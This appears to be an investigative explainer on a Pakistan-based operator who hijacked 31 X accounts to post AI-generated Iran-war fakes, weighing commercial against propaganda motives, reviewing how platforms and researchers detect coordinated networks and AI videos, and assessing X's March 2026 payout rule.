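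He may not have expected to collect anything in March. A war that dominated the news could have brought some of the accounts to five million impressions and 500 paying followers within weeks. He could then have applied with those accounts and dropped the rest, putting off the problem of identity until he knew the effort was worth it. But he couldn't have put it off forever, because X's payments covered at most the previous 90 days.

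Selling the accounts would have avoided the identity check. Stolen social media accounts have been sold for years. Krebs on Security (2021), a cybercrime news site, described middlemen on the forum OGUsers who held a buyer's money until the seller handed over the login details. One advertised that he had been doing this since 2014. A buyer in a supported country could have renamed an account again after it had gained followers, then applied for payouts with real documents. A sale would fit a Pakistani operator better than direct payouts, but no report mentions an offer to sell any of the 31 accounts, and it's unclear what they would have fetched.

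The man could also have misunderstood the programme. Many people know that X pays for views, but far fewer have read the list of payout countries. ThePrint points out that X pays in dollars, which makes the programme more attractive where the local currency is weak. Bier's remark about "broke people" chasing creator revenue describes what he thought such operators wanted, and it would be just as true of someone who had no way to get paid. If the man waited to buy Premium until a video took off, he would have spent little beyond his time and whatever he paid for the accounts.

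Growing the accounts first and dealing with payment later seems the most likely of these plans, because it needs no false documents at the start and no accounts that X had already approved. X could check most of this in its own records, which would show whether any of the 31 accounts had applied for payment and under whose identity.

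## Was the motive money or propaganda?

Bier said the motive was money. When another user asked whether someone was paying for the AI propaganda, he replied that it was "just broke people trying to scalp creator rev share", according to NDTV. In a second reply, quoted by IANS, he said, "In 99 per cent of cases, it's just people looking to game monetization." He also confirmed that X had recently done a sweep of "IDF Girl" accounts run from Pakistan, and said the people behind them cared about impressions and had no interest in the politics.

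He is probably right, but his evidence doesn't justify his level of confidence. Both replies describe a type of operator without giving any facts about the man with the 31 accounts.

Bier's 99 percent figure is hard to use as evidence because he didn't say what he was counting. He may have meant all accounts that post AI war videos, or only the networks X catches, or just "almost always". X has published no data behind the figure. The figure also leaves out everyone X failed to catch, and a careful government operation is more likely to escape detection than a man who gives 31 accounts nearly the same name. Still, Bier sees far more of these operators than any outsider does, so his impression has some value.

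### What the "IDF Girl" accounts show

The "IDF Girl" sweep is his best evidence. X hasn't released any of the accounts, but the name suggests that they imitated a popular kind of video. *Dancing in uniform* (Bösch and Divon, 2026) examines female Israeli soldiers on TikTok, using 200 accounts and 500 videos. It describes a surge in clips that mix dancing and flirtation with military imagery after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Anyone who wanted views could copy the format and expect an audience.

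An Iranian propagandist would have little reason to make Israeli soldiers look charming, but someone paid by the view would lose nothing by it. "IDF Girl" and videos of Tel Aviv burning appeal to mostly different people, and X did not consider which side viewers were on when it calculated payments. If one man ran both kinds of account, it would be hard to explain except by money.

But Bier didn't say that one man ran both. Two operators with opposite loyalties could also have produced what X saw, though that seems unlikely, since Pakistan doesn't recognise Israel and sincere Pakistani fans of the Israeli army must be rare. So the sweep is good evidence that some people in Pakistan post war content for whichever side draws views. It is weaker evidence about this man, who may have had nothing to do with them.

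The "IDF Girl" accounts could themselves have been propaganda. People running influence operations sometimes pose as members of a foreign public for months to win trust before changing the subject, as Iranian operators did with fake Scottish and Texan personas. Bier didn't describe what the "IDF Girl" accounts posted, so it's unclear whether they did anything similar.

A man who is "broke" might be chasing X's payouts, or he might be working for a client who pays him to post. X can see who applies for revenue sharing, but it wouldn't see a client's bank transfer. The user had asked Bier about this possibility, and Bier's answer assumed the money came from X. X didn't offer payouts in Pakistan, so revenue sharing was one of the harder ways for the man to get paid.

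X also had reasons to prefer Bier's explanation. If the posters wanted payouts, X could fix the problem by changing its payout rules, which Bier had just announced it was doing. A foreign government's campaign would have been more awkward for X. In February, the Tech Transparency Project's *Iranian Officials Get Premium Treatment on X Amid Protester Crackdown* had identified more than two dozen accounts of Iranian officials, agencies and state media with paid subscriptions, a possible breach of US sanctions. Wired sent X five of the accounts. Four soon lost their blue checks, and the total later rose to 16.

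Nobody has shown that any of this shaped Bier's reply. His explanation was also unflattering to X, because he was admitting that the company's own payments had attracted people who faked war footage. That is some reason to doubt that he chose it only to make X look good.

### The case for propaganda

NDTV wrote that the man had used the accounts to push "fabricated, pro-Iran content". The article describes none of the videos, and it later quotes Bier saying that such people don't care about politics.

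Bulut, writing for the Jewish news service JNS, goes further and treats the network as part of a propaganda campaign, but offers no evidence about the operator beyond Bier's post. Bulut also concedes that creators fake war content partly to earn money. Apostolos Pistolas, the analyst Bulut interviews, mostly agrees with Bier about the motive. He describes "opportunistic networks, frequently traced to Pakistan" that post pro-Iran material for advertising revenue or clicks.

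A better argument for the "pro-Iran" label is that most of the war's AI fakes seem to have favoured Iran. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, a New York Times analysis, Thompson (2026) identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks. They included Israelis cowering from explosions in Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead and American warships under attack. A study by the analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda, according to *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, The Decoder's summary of the analysis. Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University, said the aim was to exaggerate Iran's strength and the damage to America's allies.

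Given those odds, an operator who posted whatever was circulating would have posted mostly pro-Iran videos. NDTV's label is probably right about much of the content, but it is very weak evidence of motive, because someone who only wanted views would have chosen the same clips. Iran was at a military disadvantage, and its supporters wanted to see victories. There was little real footage of any, so AI-generated videos could meet that demand.

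Cyabra went further and reported a coordinated pro-Iran campaign with more than 145 million views in under two weeks, nearly three-quarters of them on TikTok. It inferred that the operation was centralised from synchronised posting, reused content and fixed sets of hashtags. Reused content is weak evidence of central control, because hundreds of people were posting the same Tel Aviv video in the same week. Synchronised posting is stronger evidence, though a commercial network can synchronise its accounts too. Cyabra also classed only 19 percent of the accounts it analysed as inauthentic.

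Other researchers were more cautious about motive. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank with no obvious reason to play down Iran's role, told PolitiFact that he had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war (Tuquero, 2026). He said that some appeared to be monetised and therefore commercially driven. This is the closest thing to outside support for Bier's description of Pakistani operators, although Lesser was judging by how the accounts looked and didn't mention the 31 hijacked ones.

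Tuquero also spoke to Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation Witness, who distinguished between AI fakes that the Iranian state makes and accounts that use AI to spread the state's story. She thought the second group's motives were hard to know, since its members could be sincere sympathisers or contractors. If the man in Pakistan did post pro-Iran videos, he would belong in this second group, and the videos alone couldn't show whether he was a sympathiser or a contractor.

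### Posting against one's own beliefs

An operator's content can be very far from his opinions, to judge by one devout Muslim in Pakistan who explained his work to reporters. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) doesn't name him, for his safety. He ran a Facebook page called Britain Today, which had 192,000 followers and posted anti-Muslim material for a British audience, including calls to deport every Muslim from the country. In the week after the Iran war began, an AI video from his accounts showed Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, in Islamic dress, calling Britain "a proud Muslim country". It drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram.

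The same man ran other accounts that shared Quran verses, and he used the title "Hafiz", given to people who have memorised the whole book. He told the reporters in Urdu, "We have no interest in news," and said the Facebook page earned him about $1,500 a month, more than ten times the average Pakistani wage.

He also said that his English was too poor to understand the posts. The Bureau doubted this, since the pictures alone made much of their meaning clear, and a man confronted by a British Muslim reporter had good reason to claim ignorance. Whether or not he understood them, the posts on Britain Today suggested the opposite of what he believed.

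The creator had paid other creators for lessons and watched tutorials on YouTube, one of which he sent to the Bureau. In it, the presenter searches Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news and finds a summary of the latest on the US-Iran war. He pastes it into CapCut, a video editor that generates a clip from the text, and has ChatGPT make the thumbnail. The tutorial teaches what Bier had described as "jumping on any relevant trend", and uses the same war as its example. The creator said he also taught students of his own for free.

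The case of Britain Today's owner shows that the business Bier described exists in Pakistan and can pay well, but not that the man with the 31 accounts was in it. Britain Today was on Facebook, where Meta pays on different terms from X, and the Bureau doesn't suggest that its owner had hacked anyone.

A much larger example comes from YouTube. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes 26 channels in English and Russian with names that sounded like news outlets. Together they had close to two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views, with over half the views on a single channel. Artificial voices read scripts that mixed real news with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv.

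The channels repeatedly switched topics, often together. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan. They then moved to Ukraine, and some later turned to unrest in Iran and its tensions with the United States. DFRLab thought the pattern was consistent with testing one conflict after another to see which drew the biggest response. These shifts are hard to explain by any government's interests, but a business that sells attention would naturally follow its audience.

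DFRLab could not determine whether the 26 YouTube channels earned any money. Advertisements ran on their videos, but that shows only that YouTube considered the videos suitable for advertising. Researchers could not settle the question even though the channels are public, so Bier's claim about the 31 X accounts, which nobody can identify, deserves some caution.

### Two pro-Iran networks with unclear motives

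The two networks ISD studied are closer to the Pakistani case because they posted about the same war on the same platform. ISD called the 23-account network BRICS4CLICKS. Together the two networks drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war.

| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 23 | 18 |
| Apparent location | West Asia | South or Southeast Asia for 14 of the 18 |
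| Views in the first month | More than 772 million | More than 370 million |
| Most viewed post | A list of countries whose ships could pass the Strait of Hormuz | A rumour that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was dead |
| Prominent accounts that engaged with it | Iranian embassies in South Africa and Australia; Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna | George Galloway, a former British MP; Alexander Dugin, a Russian nationalist philosopher |

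Some of ISD's findings suggest a commercial motive. All the Verified4War accounts had paid for Premium, and nearly two-thirds of the BRICS4CLICKS accounts had done so since February. Verified4War also posted questions such as "do you stand with Iran", a common way to draw replies. X no longer paid for replies by then, but they can still help a post spread.

Other findings could suggest that the operators believed what they posted. Both networks supported only one side, and ISD reports nothing like "IDF Girl" in either. BRICS4CLICKS also posted material that glorified the Holocaust and praised Nazi Germany. The operators may have posted it out of sincere hatred or because they had found that such material was popular.

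The embassies' reposts show that the content was useful to Iran, but they aren't proof that Iran commissioned it. A diplomat can share a post without knowing who wrote it, and embassies have every reason to share claims that their side is winning. ISD found no other sign that either network was state-backed and concluded that it was unclear whether the motives were financial or ideological.

No source links either network to the 31 accounts. Verified4War's location could fit, since ISD places it in "South Asia or Southeast Asia", but that area includes many countries besides Pakistan. The dates don't match well either, because the Verified4War accounts changed their usernames in March. The man could have renamed the 31 accounts a second time, but only if X either missed them or restored them after finding him.

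FDD ran into the same difficulty with a smaller group in *Pro-Iranian X Accounts Posing as Chinese, Russian, and North Korean* (2026), which examined eight accounts that had reposted one another 286 times and published identical content 132 times by 11 March. X's location labels placed six of them in West Asia. Several drew on Iranian state media, but they also used Turkish and Arabic sources, and FDD could not say who was behind them. The start dates didn't help much either. Seven accounts began posting after the strikes of 28 February, and the eighth began the day before, the same date as the renaming in Pakistan.

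### How researchers tied one network to Iran

Researchers have attributed some accounts to the Iranian state, using evidence very different from anything public about the 31. In *From Texas to Tehran*, a report from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, Murray and Linvill (2026) attribute at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects the regime. One set posted in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile. The other posted in English and claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland.

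*How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British and Irish accounts shared pictures of Scottish scenery, supported independence and attacked the British government. Real Scottish and Irish people talked to them. Many of the accounts used stolen or AI-generated photographs of women. When the war began, the accounts switched to footage of Iranian strikes, tributes to Khamenei and AI images of wrecked American bases.

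Several kinds of evidence supported the attribution:

- The accounts changed subject at the same time and posted the same footage with the same hashtags.
- According to The Jerusalem Post, metadata connected eight of the nine Instagram accounts to Iran.
- The accounts that posed as Latina women posted at nearly identical times and in nearly identical volumes, all through X's web version.
- One supposedly British account copied another's post and left a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, which suggests that its operator was switching between keyboards.

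The Persian character is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, since millions of Persian speakers live outside Iran and many of them oppose its government. The Instagram metadata is better evidence, and Iran's internet shutdown may strengthen it. Tuquero reports that the government was restricting internet access during the war, and that on 10 March its spokesperson promised connections to "those who can carry our voice further". Someone who could post regularly from inside Iran that month probably had official permission.

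Attributing the accounts to the IRGC in particular requires more evidence than linking them to Iran. In an earlier report, the Clemson Media Forensics Hub had attributed a similar network of invented British users, who also backed Scottish independence, to people working for or on behalf of the IRGC, and explained why in an appendix. The new report, as quoted by the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection, adds that BBC Verify's look at X's location data also pointed to Iran, though this passage may refer to the earlier accounts.

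The only comparable fact about the Pakistan-based network is its country, and being based in Pakistan doesn't imply a link to Tehran the way being based in Iran might. Researchers have no posts or metadata to check, and nobody has found such a link so far.

The method doesn't look much like the IRGC's either. Darren Linvill, the report's co-author, told PolitiFact that Iranian campaigns create accounts by hand and gradually work them into particular communities. The man in Pakistan used stolen accounts and gave them all roughly the same name on a single day, which looks more like someone in a hurry to catch a trend. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Iran also spreads propaganda in cruder ways, and a contractor might work differently from the IRGC's own staff.

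Money is the more likely motive, because the trade exists in Pakistan, the renaming fits it, and nobody has produced any sign of a sponsor. The strongest reason for doubt is that a man in Pakistan would have found it hard to collect X's payouts, but he could have planned to sell the accounts or not known about the difficulty. He may also have sympathised with Iran and been glad to make money as well. Evidence that he also ran pro-Israel accounts would nearly settle the question in favour of money.

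### Useful to Iran without working for it

A man who cared only about money could still have helped Iran. The Arizona Daily Star carried a report that accounts associated with the Iranian government had shared an AI-generated video to exaggerate Iran's successes. The video purported to show a high-rise in Bahrain burning after an Iranian missile strike. Anyone looking for views could have posted the same clip, and viewers would have had no way to tell the two posts apart. According to the report, users with no link to any state "contributed heavily" to the misinformation of the first days.

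According to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, Iran could not match the United States and Israel in conventional force, so it gained from anything that exaggerated its strength or wore down American support for the war. Fake videos could do this no matter who posted them, even if Iran hadn't paid for them or didn't know about them. FDD similarly thought the eight accounts it studied served Iranian interests whether their operators had "political or commercial reasons".

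Material also spread in the other direction, with Verified4War sharing Lego-style clips mocking the United States and Israel that had first become popular through Iranian state media. If that network was commercial, it was distributing a government's videos for free because they were popular.

Fakes that supported Iran could also backfire. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodstained backpack and linked it to the real bombing of a girls' school in Minab, which officials said had killed more than 170 people. Alimardani told PolitiFact that exposing such fakes helped people who denied that the attack had happened. Fakes posted by strangers for money could discredit real footage in the same way.

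The effect of the 31 accounts' videos is even harder to judge than the motive, because X hasn't said how many people saw them. The motive matters more for deciding what X should do about the next network. Ending payouts removes the incentive for people who post for money, but a propagandist with another source of income would carry on.

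## How was the network detected?

X hasn't explained how it found the man. According to NDTV, Bier wrote only that "last night, we found a guy in Pakistan" and that X was "getting much faster at detecting this". X could have found him through an automated alert, a complaint from someone who had lost an account, or an employee who noticed several accounts with the same name.

His post allows a rough estimate of how long the accounts lasted under their new names. If "last night" was Monday in California, as seems most likely, they lasted between 66 hours (from the end of Friday 27 February to 6 pm on Monday) and 96 hours (from the start of Friday to the end of Monday). If he meant Tuesday night, they lasted a day longer.

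Three or four days may well be fast, but judging whether X was getting faster would require an earlier figure. It's also unclear whether the delay should be counted from the renaming. If X's systems react to break-ins, they may have missed these accounts for months, and if they react to fake videos, the delay began with the first video, whose date Bier didn't give.

Even a full list of intervals could mislead, because it would include only the networks X finds. If a company caught careless operators in three days but never caught careful ones, its average would still be three days. Some accounts lasted longer that month. "Times of Iran News", the main account in the Verified4War network, changed its name in March and was still running when ISD's monitoring period ended on March 27. X removed it soon afterwards. By mid-April X had taken down many, but not all, of the accounts in ISD's two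 networks, and ISD couldn't tell whether X knew the accounts were connected.

### Linking the accounts to one man

Detecting this network could have involved both working out that one person ran the 31 accounts and recognising that their videos were AI-made. Either task can be done without the other. The hijacked accounts would still have been a network if they had posted only genuine footage, and an honest user can share an AI video by mistake. X could have removed the accounts as stolen without assessing their videos.

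Bier publicly described two detection methods, Community Notes and metadata, which apply only to videos. Neither could show that two accounts had the same operator, so the explanation below of how X linked the accounts is inferred from what platforms generally record.

Login records are the obvious place to start, because they can include the internet address, the type of device and often an identifier for the particular phone or browser. A man who switched between 31 accounts on one phone would leave the same identifier on all of them. A shared identifier doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a marketing agency might run dozens of clients' accounts from one laptop. A shared internet address is even weaker evidence, because mobile operators often give many customers the same one.

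The login history of hijacked accounts is more revealing than shared devices or connections alone. Before the takeover, 31 unrelated owners would have logged in on different devices, probably in different countries. Afterwards, all the logins would come from the same few devices or connections, a change that is hard to explain innocently.

A hijacker also has to replace the email address and phone number on an account, or the owner can reset the password. X would see those changes, and the new addresses might share a provider or follow a pattern. But if the man had bought the accounts, the seller might have made the changes long before, and those changes would lead X to the seller instead.

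Payment details could be better evidence than any of this, because Stripe checks who receives the money. But X would have them only if the man had applied for payouts, and he may not have done so within a few days. If he had bought Premium subscriptions for all 31 accounts with one bank card, that would be nearly as good.

Most likely, the matching names or a complaint drew X's attention to some of the accounts, and X then used login records to find the others and trace the network to Pakistan. That would explain why Bier could give a country and an exact count so soon.

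### Why the matching names matter

Username changes are fairly uncommon. In *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020) examined 446 million accounts in an archive of one percent of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. They found that 13.3 percent, or about 59 million, had changed their username, an average of roughly 18,000 accounts a day. The true number of changes was higher, because the archive misses many and some people make several.

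Thousands of other people probably renamed their accounts on 27 February, but it was unusual for 31 of that day's new names to be versions of the same three words. X could find such a group by listing each day's renamed accounts and sorting them by spelling.

The date also suggests that the accounts were connected. Far fewer people had a reason to call an account "Iran War Monitor" on 27 February than a week into the war, when many unconnected people might have thought of the name.

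Groups of accounts sometimes change names together for innocent reasons. A news company might rebrand its regional accounts, or a singer's fans may celebrate an album. Elmas and colleagues found many teenage pop fans who kept changing their profiles to express their admiration. The researchers also mention the British Conservative Party's press office, which renamed its account "FactCheckUK" in 2019. The new name was misleading, but the profile's description still identified the party.

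Elmas and colleagues define "misleading repurposing" narrowly, as a change in an account's identity or purpose that hides its past from the public. The 31 accounts almost certainly meet this definition. By contrast, a company's rebranded accounts would usually mention the old name somewhere, and their login records would already have overlapped before the change.

To find other cases, the researchers compared the last archived profile under an old username with the first one under the new username. Their software counted how many letters would have to change to turn one name or description into the other, and searched for leftover phrases that connected the two. In hand-labelled examples, about 32 percent of the repurposed accounts had lost tweets around the time of the change, against 5 percent of the others. In a set of state-linked accounts, the repurposed ones had often been inactive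 for a long time beforehand, which would fit the theft of abandoned accounts.

On popular accounts, the version of the software that scored best overall caught 92.7 percent of the repurposed accounts but also flagged 37.4 percent of those that had not been repurposed. This was a hard test because an earlier version had already picked out all these accounts as suspicious. Still, Elmas and colleagues advise having an expert check every result, and say platforms could do better because they have richer data than outsiders. The software flagged 106,548 of 1.57 million popular accounts, and Twitter had suspended about a fifth of those flagged by May 2022.

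False alarms are a bigger problem when the target is rare. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) compared two snapshots of about 1.4 million YouTube channels and estimated that 0.25 percent had changed identity within three months, not counting small edits such as adding "The" to a name. At that rate, 1.4 million channels would include about 3,500 repurposed ones. A test that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one percent of the rest would produce about 14,000 false alarms, four for every correct result. A platform that suspended accounts based on one such signal would mostly punish innocent people, so it makes sense to combine several signals.

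YouTube gives each channel a permanent ID, so Cuevas and colleagues could track channels that changed names. X accounts also have permanent IDs, which Elmas and colleagues used to match old profiles to new ones. If X had published the IDs of the 31 accounts, researchers could have done the same, but this would also have exposed the victims, which may be a reason X didn't do it.

### Looking for accounts that behave alike

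Researchers outside a platform have no login records, so they usually look for accounts that share the same content. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) links accounts that use the same hashtags, web addresses or images, post similar text, or repost the same users. Such overlap can suggest coordination if it is unlikely to be chance.

Working out what is unlikely is the difficult part, because two people who post constantly about a war will share a lot of hashtags without ever having met. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, deal with this by comparing each pair of accounts with random pairs. They first give the pair a similarity score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same items in the same proportions), with more weight on rare items. Then they simulate 100,000 pairs that are just as active but choose items at random, in proportion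 to each item's popularity. If β of those pairs are at least as similar as the real one, then

p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

A small p means that chance would rarely produce so much overlap. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity score, about 0.74, but p was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the busier one. Chance alone would usually have produced at least as much overlap as the busier pair showed.

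Silva and colleagues tested several versions of the method on nine operations that Twitter had already identified. The best version multiplies the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, so that several mildly suspicious signs can add up. On average, it ranked a random account from the operation above a random ordinary account about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The results varied widely between operations. The method was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation but ranked accounts correctly only 34 percent of the time on one of the Iranian ones.

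The method might have missed the entire Pakistan-based network. It only analyses accounts with at least ten posts of a given kind, and if the 31 accounts only uploaded videos, without hashtags or links, it would have nothing to compare. In one Chinese operation, only 124 of 699 accounts left enough evidence to analyse.

Another approach is to compare an account with its own past. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) turns an account's history into a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. It then cuts the string into short pieces and measures how much each differs from what came before. Most people's habits change a little. Automated accounts often change either hardly at all or very abruptly, and accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways.

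This method should work well on hijacked accounts. If an account's owner had posted about football twice a month and the account then began posting missile videos every hour, the change would be obvious, and 31 accounts would show it at about the same time. But Ariyarathne and colleagues point out that genuine users change too. The outbreak of a war can make a quiet user post constantly, so this signal would be unreliable on its own at such a time.

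### What could an ordinary user see?

Anyone could have opened About This Account on any of the 31 profiles by clicking the joining date. The page shows when an account joined, where it appears to be based, how often its username has changed and when it last changed, according to NDTV's *X's "About this account" feature faces accuracy complaints by users* (2025). Indicator's *What investigators need to know about X's new "About this account" feature* adds that the page shows how the account connects to X, such as through a particular country's app store, and when the account got its blue check.

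For the 31 accounts, the page would probably have shown a joining date well before the war and a username change at the end of February. Each is common, but someone who opened several of the accounts and saw the same date for the username change would have had good reason to be suspicious. The fields NDTV lists don't include earlier usernames, so the page wouldn't have shown what the accounts used to be.

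A location in Pakistan wouldn't have revealed much either, because whoever runs "Iran War Monitor" doesn't claim to be based anywhere in particular. It would be more suspicious if X showed Karachi as the location of an account whose owner claimed to be Texan.

The location X shows can also be wrong, because X infers it from the internet addresses an account uses. Soon after the feature launched in November 2025, a Canadian user complained that X had placed them in the United States, and Bier replied that Starlink, the satellite internet service, "threw us off". Another account appeared to come from Korea because its owner had registered through a VPN. Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) criticises X for not explaining how it determines locations and warns that the feature endangers activists and journalists who have fled repressive governments. Users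 can choose to show a region instead of a country, but Human Rights Watch found no way to hide the location completely.

*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a false location means. The researchers followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be American, half of which X placed abroad. Those placed abroad were more likely to have changed their usernames and to have a VPN warning, and they posted more scams and cryptocurrency promotion. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 125 of these 4,100 accounts, compared with 14 of the others, but 97 percent of the accounts with a mismatch had not been suspended. Some of their owners had presumably moved abroad. The researchers conclude that platforms should treat a mismatch as a warning sign and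 not as grounds for punishment.

The feature also seems to affect operators more than readers. After it launched, the accounts with a mismatch cut their posting by 13.1 percent compared with the others, but the average number of reposts and replies per post didn't measurably change. Chuai and colleagues suspect that most people never saw the information, because X shows it on the profile and not beside each post. To see the information, someone who came across an "Iran War Monitor" video while scrolling would have had to open the profile and click on a date.

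### How ISD found two networks from outside

ISD's analysts started with accounts that appeared in their own "For You" feeds. They recorded by hand each account's username, creation date, location, blue-check status and how it connected to X. They then used monitoring software to see whose posts the accounts were reposting, which led them to more accounts, and mapped who amplified whom. Finally, they searched for identical posts that several accounts had published within a short time.

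Reposts were some of the strongest evidence of a network. In BRICS4CLICKS, 82 percent of reposts were of other accounts in the network, as were 91 percent in Verified4War. Nearly 300 of Verified4War's reposts were of "Times of Iran News", the account that had changed its name 69 times. Within one 24-hour period, seven Verified4War accounts shared the same image about Netanyahu's supposed death, with similar or identical text.

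These percentages may be inflated because ISD found accounts by following reposts, which tends to produce a group whose members repost one another. Even so, 91 percent is very high for supposedly independent accounts, and ISD had other evidence, such as the matching dates of blue checks and username changes.

Location was less decisive evidence, and ISD warned that VPNs could distort location data. Four of the 18 Verified4War accounts didn't fit the South or Southeast Asian pattern, but ISD included them because they resembled the rest in other ways and often interacted with them.

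Starting from a "For You" feed limits what this method can find, because X's software chooses what appears there and mostly shows accounts that are already popular. If the 31 accounts had drawn few viewers, analysts might never have seen them. And if the accounts hadn't reposted one another, an analyst who found one would have had only the name to connect it to the other 30.

Citizen Lab's investigation of the network that called for regime change in Iran also began with patterns visible to outsiders. The first 37 accounts used identical strings of hashtags. All were created in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025. Citizen Lab also collected the partly hidden email addresses associated with the accounts, which X can see in full. Hijacked accounts would probably look less uniform, because different people would have opened them in different years. That would have made the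 accounts the man stole harder to link from outside, though it may not be why he stole them.

### Recognising an AI-made video

404 Media quoted Bier as saying that X would learn of unlabelled AI war videos from Community Notes or from "meta data (or other signals)". X's labelling rule applied only to accounts in its payment programme, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), so flagging a video would have had no effect under that rule on a hijacked account that hadn't joined.

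An AI tool can store provenance metadata in a video file to record that it made the video, and a platform can read this metadata when someone uploads the file. But a screen recording creates a new file without the metadata, and many apps discard it when they compress a video. A man who copied his clips from other people's accounts might have removed it without trying to. An October audit by Indicator, the publication run by Silverman and Mantzarlis, found that AI tools apply metadata unevenly and that platforms don't consistently detect it.

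Watermarks are part of the picture, so they can survive copying that destroys metadata. Some are visible, such as the Google Gemini logo that PolitiFact (2026) found in the corner of images of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran. Google also adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, which its own software can detect. But checking for SynthID can't identify videos from Sora or Seedance, so a negative result doesn't mean a video is real.

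Bier didn't say what his "other signals" were. They may include software for detecting AI-generated videos, although such tools can miss fake videos and flag real ones. People make both mistakes too. PolitiFact describes an X account that accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd in Tehran, when a photojournalist had actually taken it.

Community Notes don't depend on anything inside the file, so they can catch a fake that has lost its metadata and watermark. The difficulty is getting raters who normally disagree to approve the same note, especially about a war. Mantzarlis went through the notes that people had written by the night of Monday 2 March, about the time X found the man in Pakistan. He looked for notes about unlabelled or misleading AI images and videos of the war:

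| | Notes | Views of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| X displayed the note | 11 | More than 36 million |
| Too few ratings for X to display the note | At least 38 | 47 million |

More than half the views went to posts where someone had written a correction that ordinary users couldn't see. Assuming each note was about a different post, posts with visible notes averaged about 3.3 million views, compared with 1.2 million for the posts whose notes weren't visible. That may be because posts with more viewers also attract more raters, which also means notes often arrive late. The 36 million views include those from before a note appeared, and Mantzarlis's count doesn't show how many there were.

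The count leaves out fakes that nobody had tried to correct, so the real gap was probably larger. But some of the 38 notes may have appeared later, once more people had rated them. Anyone can check this by downloading the Community Notes data that X publishes, as Silverman and Mantzarlis have noted. Of the 49 notes, 21 cited a fact-checking website, so the system relied heavily on work that professional fact-checkers had already done.

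ISD found that AI labeling was inconsistent within a single network. A BRICS4CLICKS account called "News Now" posted an AI video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv that had an AI label and drew more than 11 million views. Other fakes from the same network, including scenes of captured American soldiers and of US jets being shot down, had no label and also drew millions of views.

Many users asked Grok whether the videos were real, but Bier never named it as one of X's detection methods. Arab News reported that Grok had wrongly identified numerous AI-made images and videos of the war as real. It was sometimes right. ThePrint describes a video that supposedly showed leaked security footage of an Israeli strike on the IRGC, which Grok identified as fake, citing a watermark that had appeared on earlier debunked clips. But users couldn't tell from the tone of an answer whether it was correct. Silverman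 and Mantzarlis link to a BOOM article about a viral video that Grok had placed in Iran, Pakistan and Kabul in different answers.

The researcher Tal Hagin told PolitiFact that a chatbot's accuracy depends partly on how someone words the question. He advised people to open the sources a chatbot cites. Doing so would have exposed the false citations in Grok's reply about the Tel Aviv video.

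## What did X change afterwards, and did it work?

None of Bier's quoted posts supports Kanchwala's report that X suspended the 31 accounts and acted to "remove their monetisation access". Bier wrote that X was "eliminating the incentive to do this". Kanchwala may have taken that to be about these accounts, but it better fits the payout rule he had just announced. Her wording also implies that the accounts had access to payouts, which X hasn't said.

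Suspension would make sense as a first step because it stops the thief from posting, but X shouldn't stop there, because it also shuts out the owner. To return the accounts, X would still have to find each owner, reset the login details and change the username back, and Bier didn't mention any of these steps.

### The rule of 3 March

X announced that, from 3 March, creators who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was made with AI would lose Creator Revenue Sharing payouts for 90 days. A second offence would mean permanent removal from the programme. According to Engadget, this was X's first rule requiring users to disclose any AI content, although X already put watermarks on images and videos made with Grok.

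Musk had announced in October 2023 that posts corrected by Community Notes would stop earning money, so a fake with a visible note was already supposed to earn nothing. Under the new policy, its poster would also lose the income from everything else on the account for three months, or about six paydays.

That could be a real deterrent for an established creator. Suppose someone's posts get ten million verified impressions a month. At the rates Timothy Graham estimated for BBC Verify, a suspension would cost that person $240 to $360, while a fake with a million verified impressions would earn $8 to $12. The gamble pays only if the chance of being caught is below about one in thirty. In Mantzarlis's count of notes on AI fakes from the first days of the war, X had displayed roughly a fifth. So even patchy detection might be enough, provided X acts on the notes it displays. (This ignores the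 followers a viral fake brings in, which could be worth more than the payout.)

A few hundred dollars is unlikely to influence people who don't depend on the money, such as the businessman Grant Cardone. Silverman and Mantzarlis mention that he shared an AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's invitation to label it.

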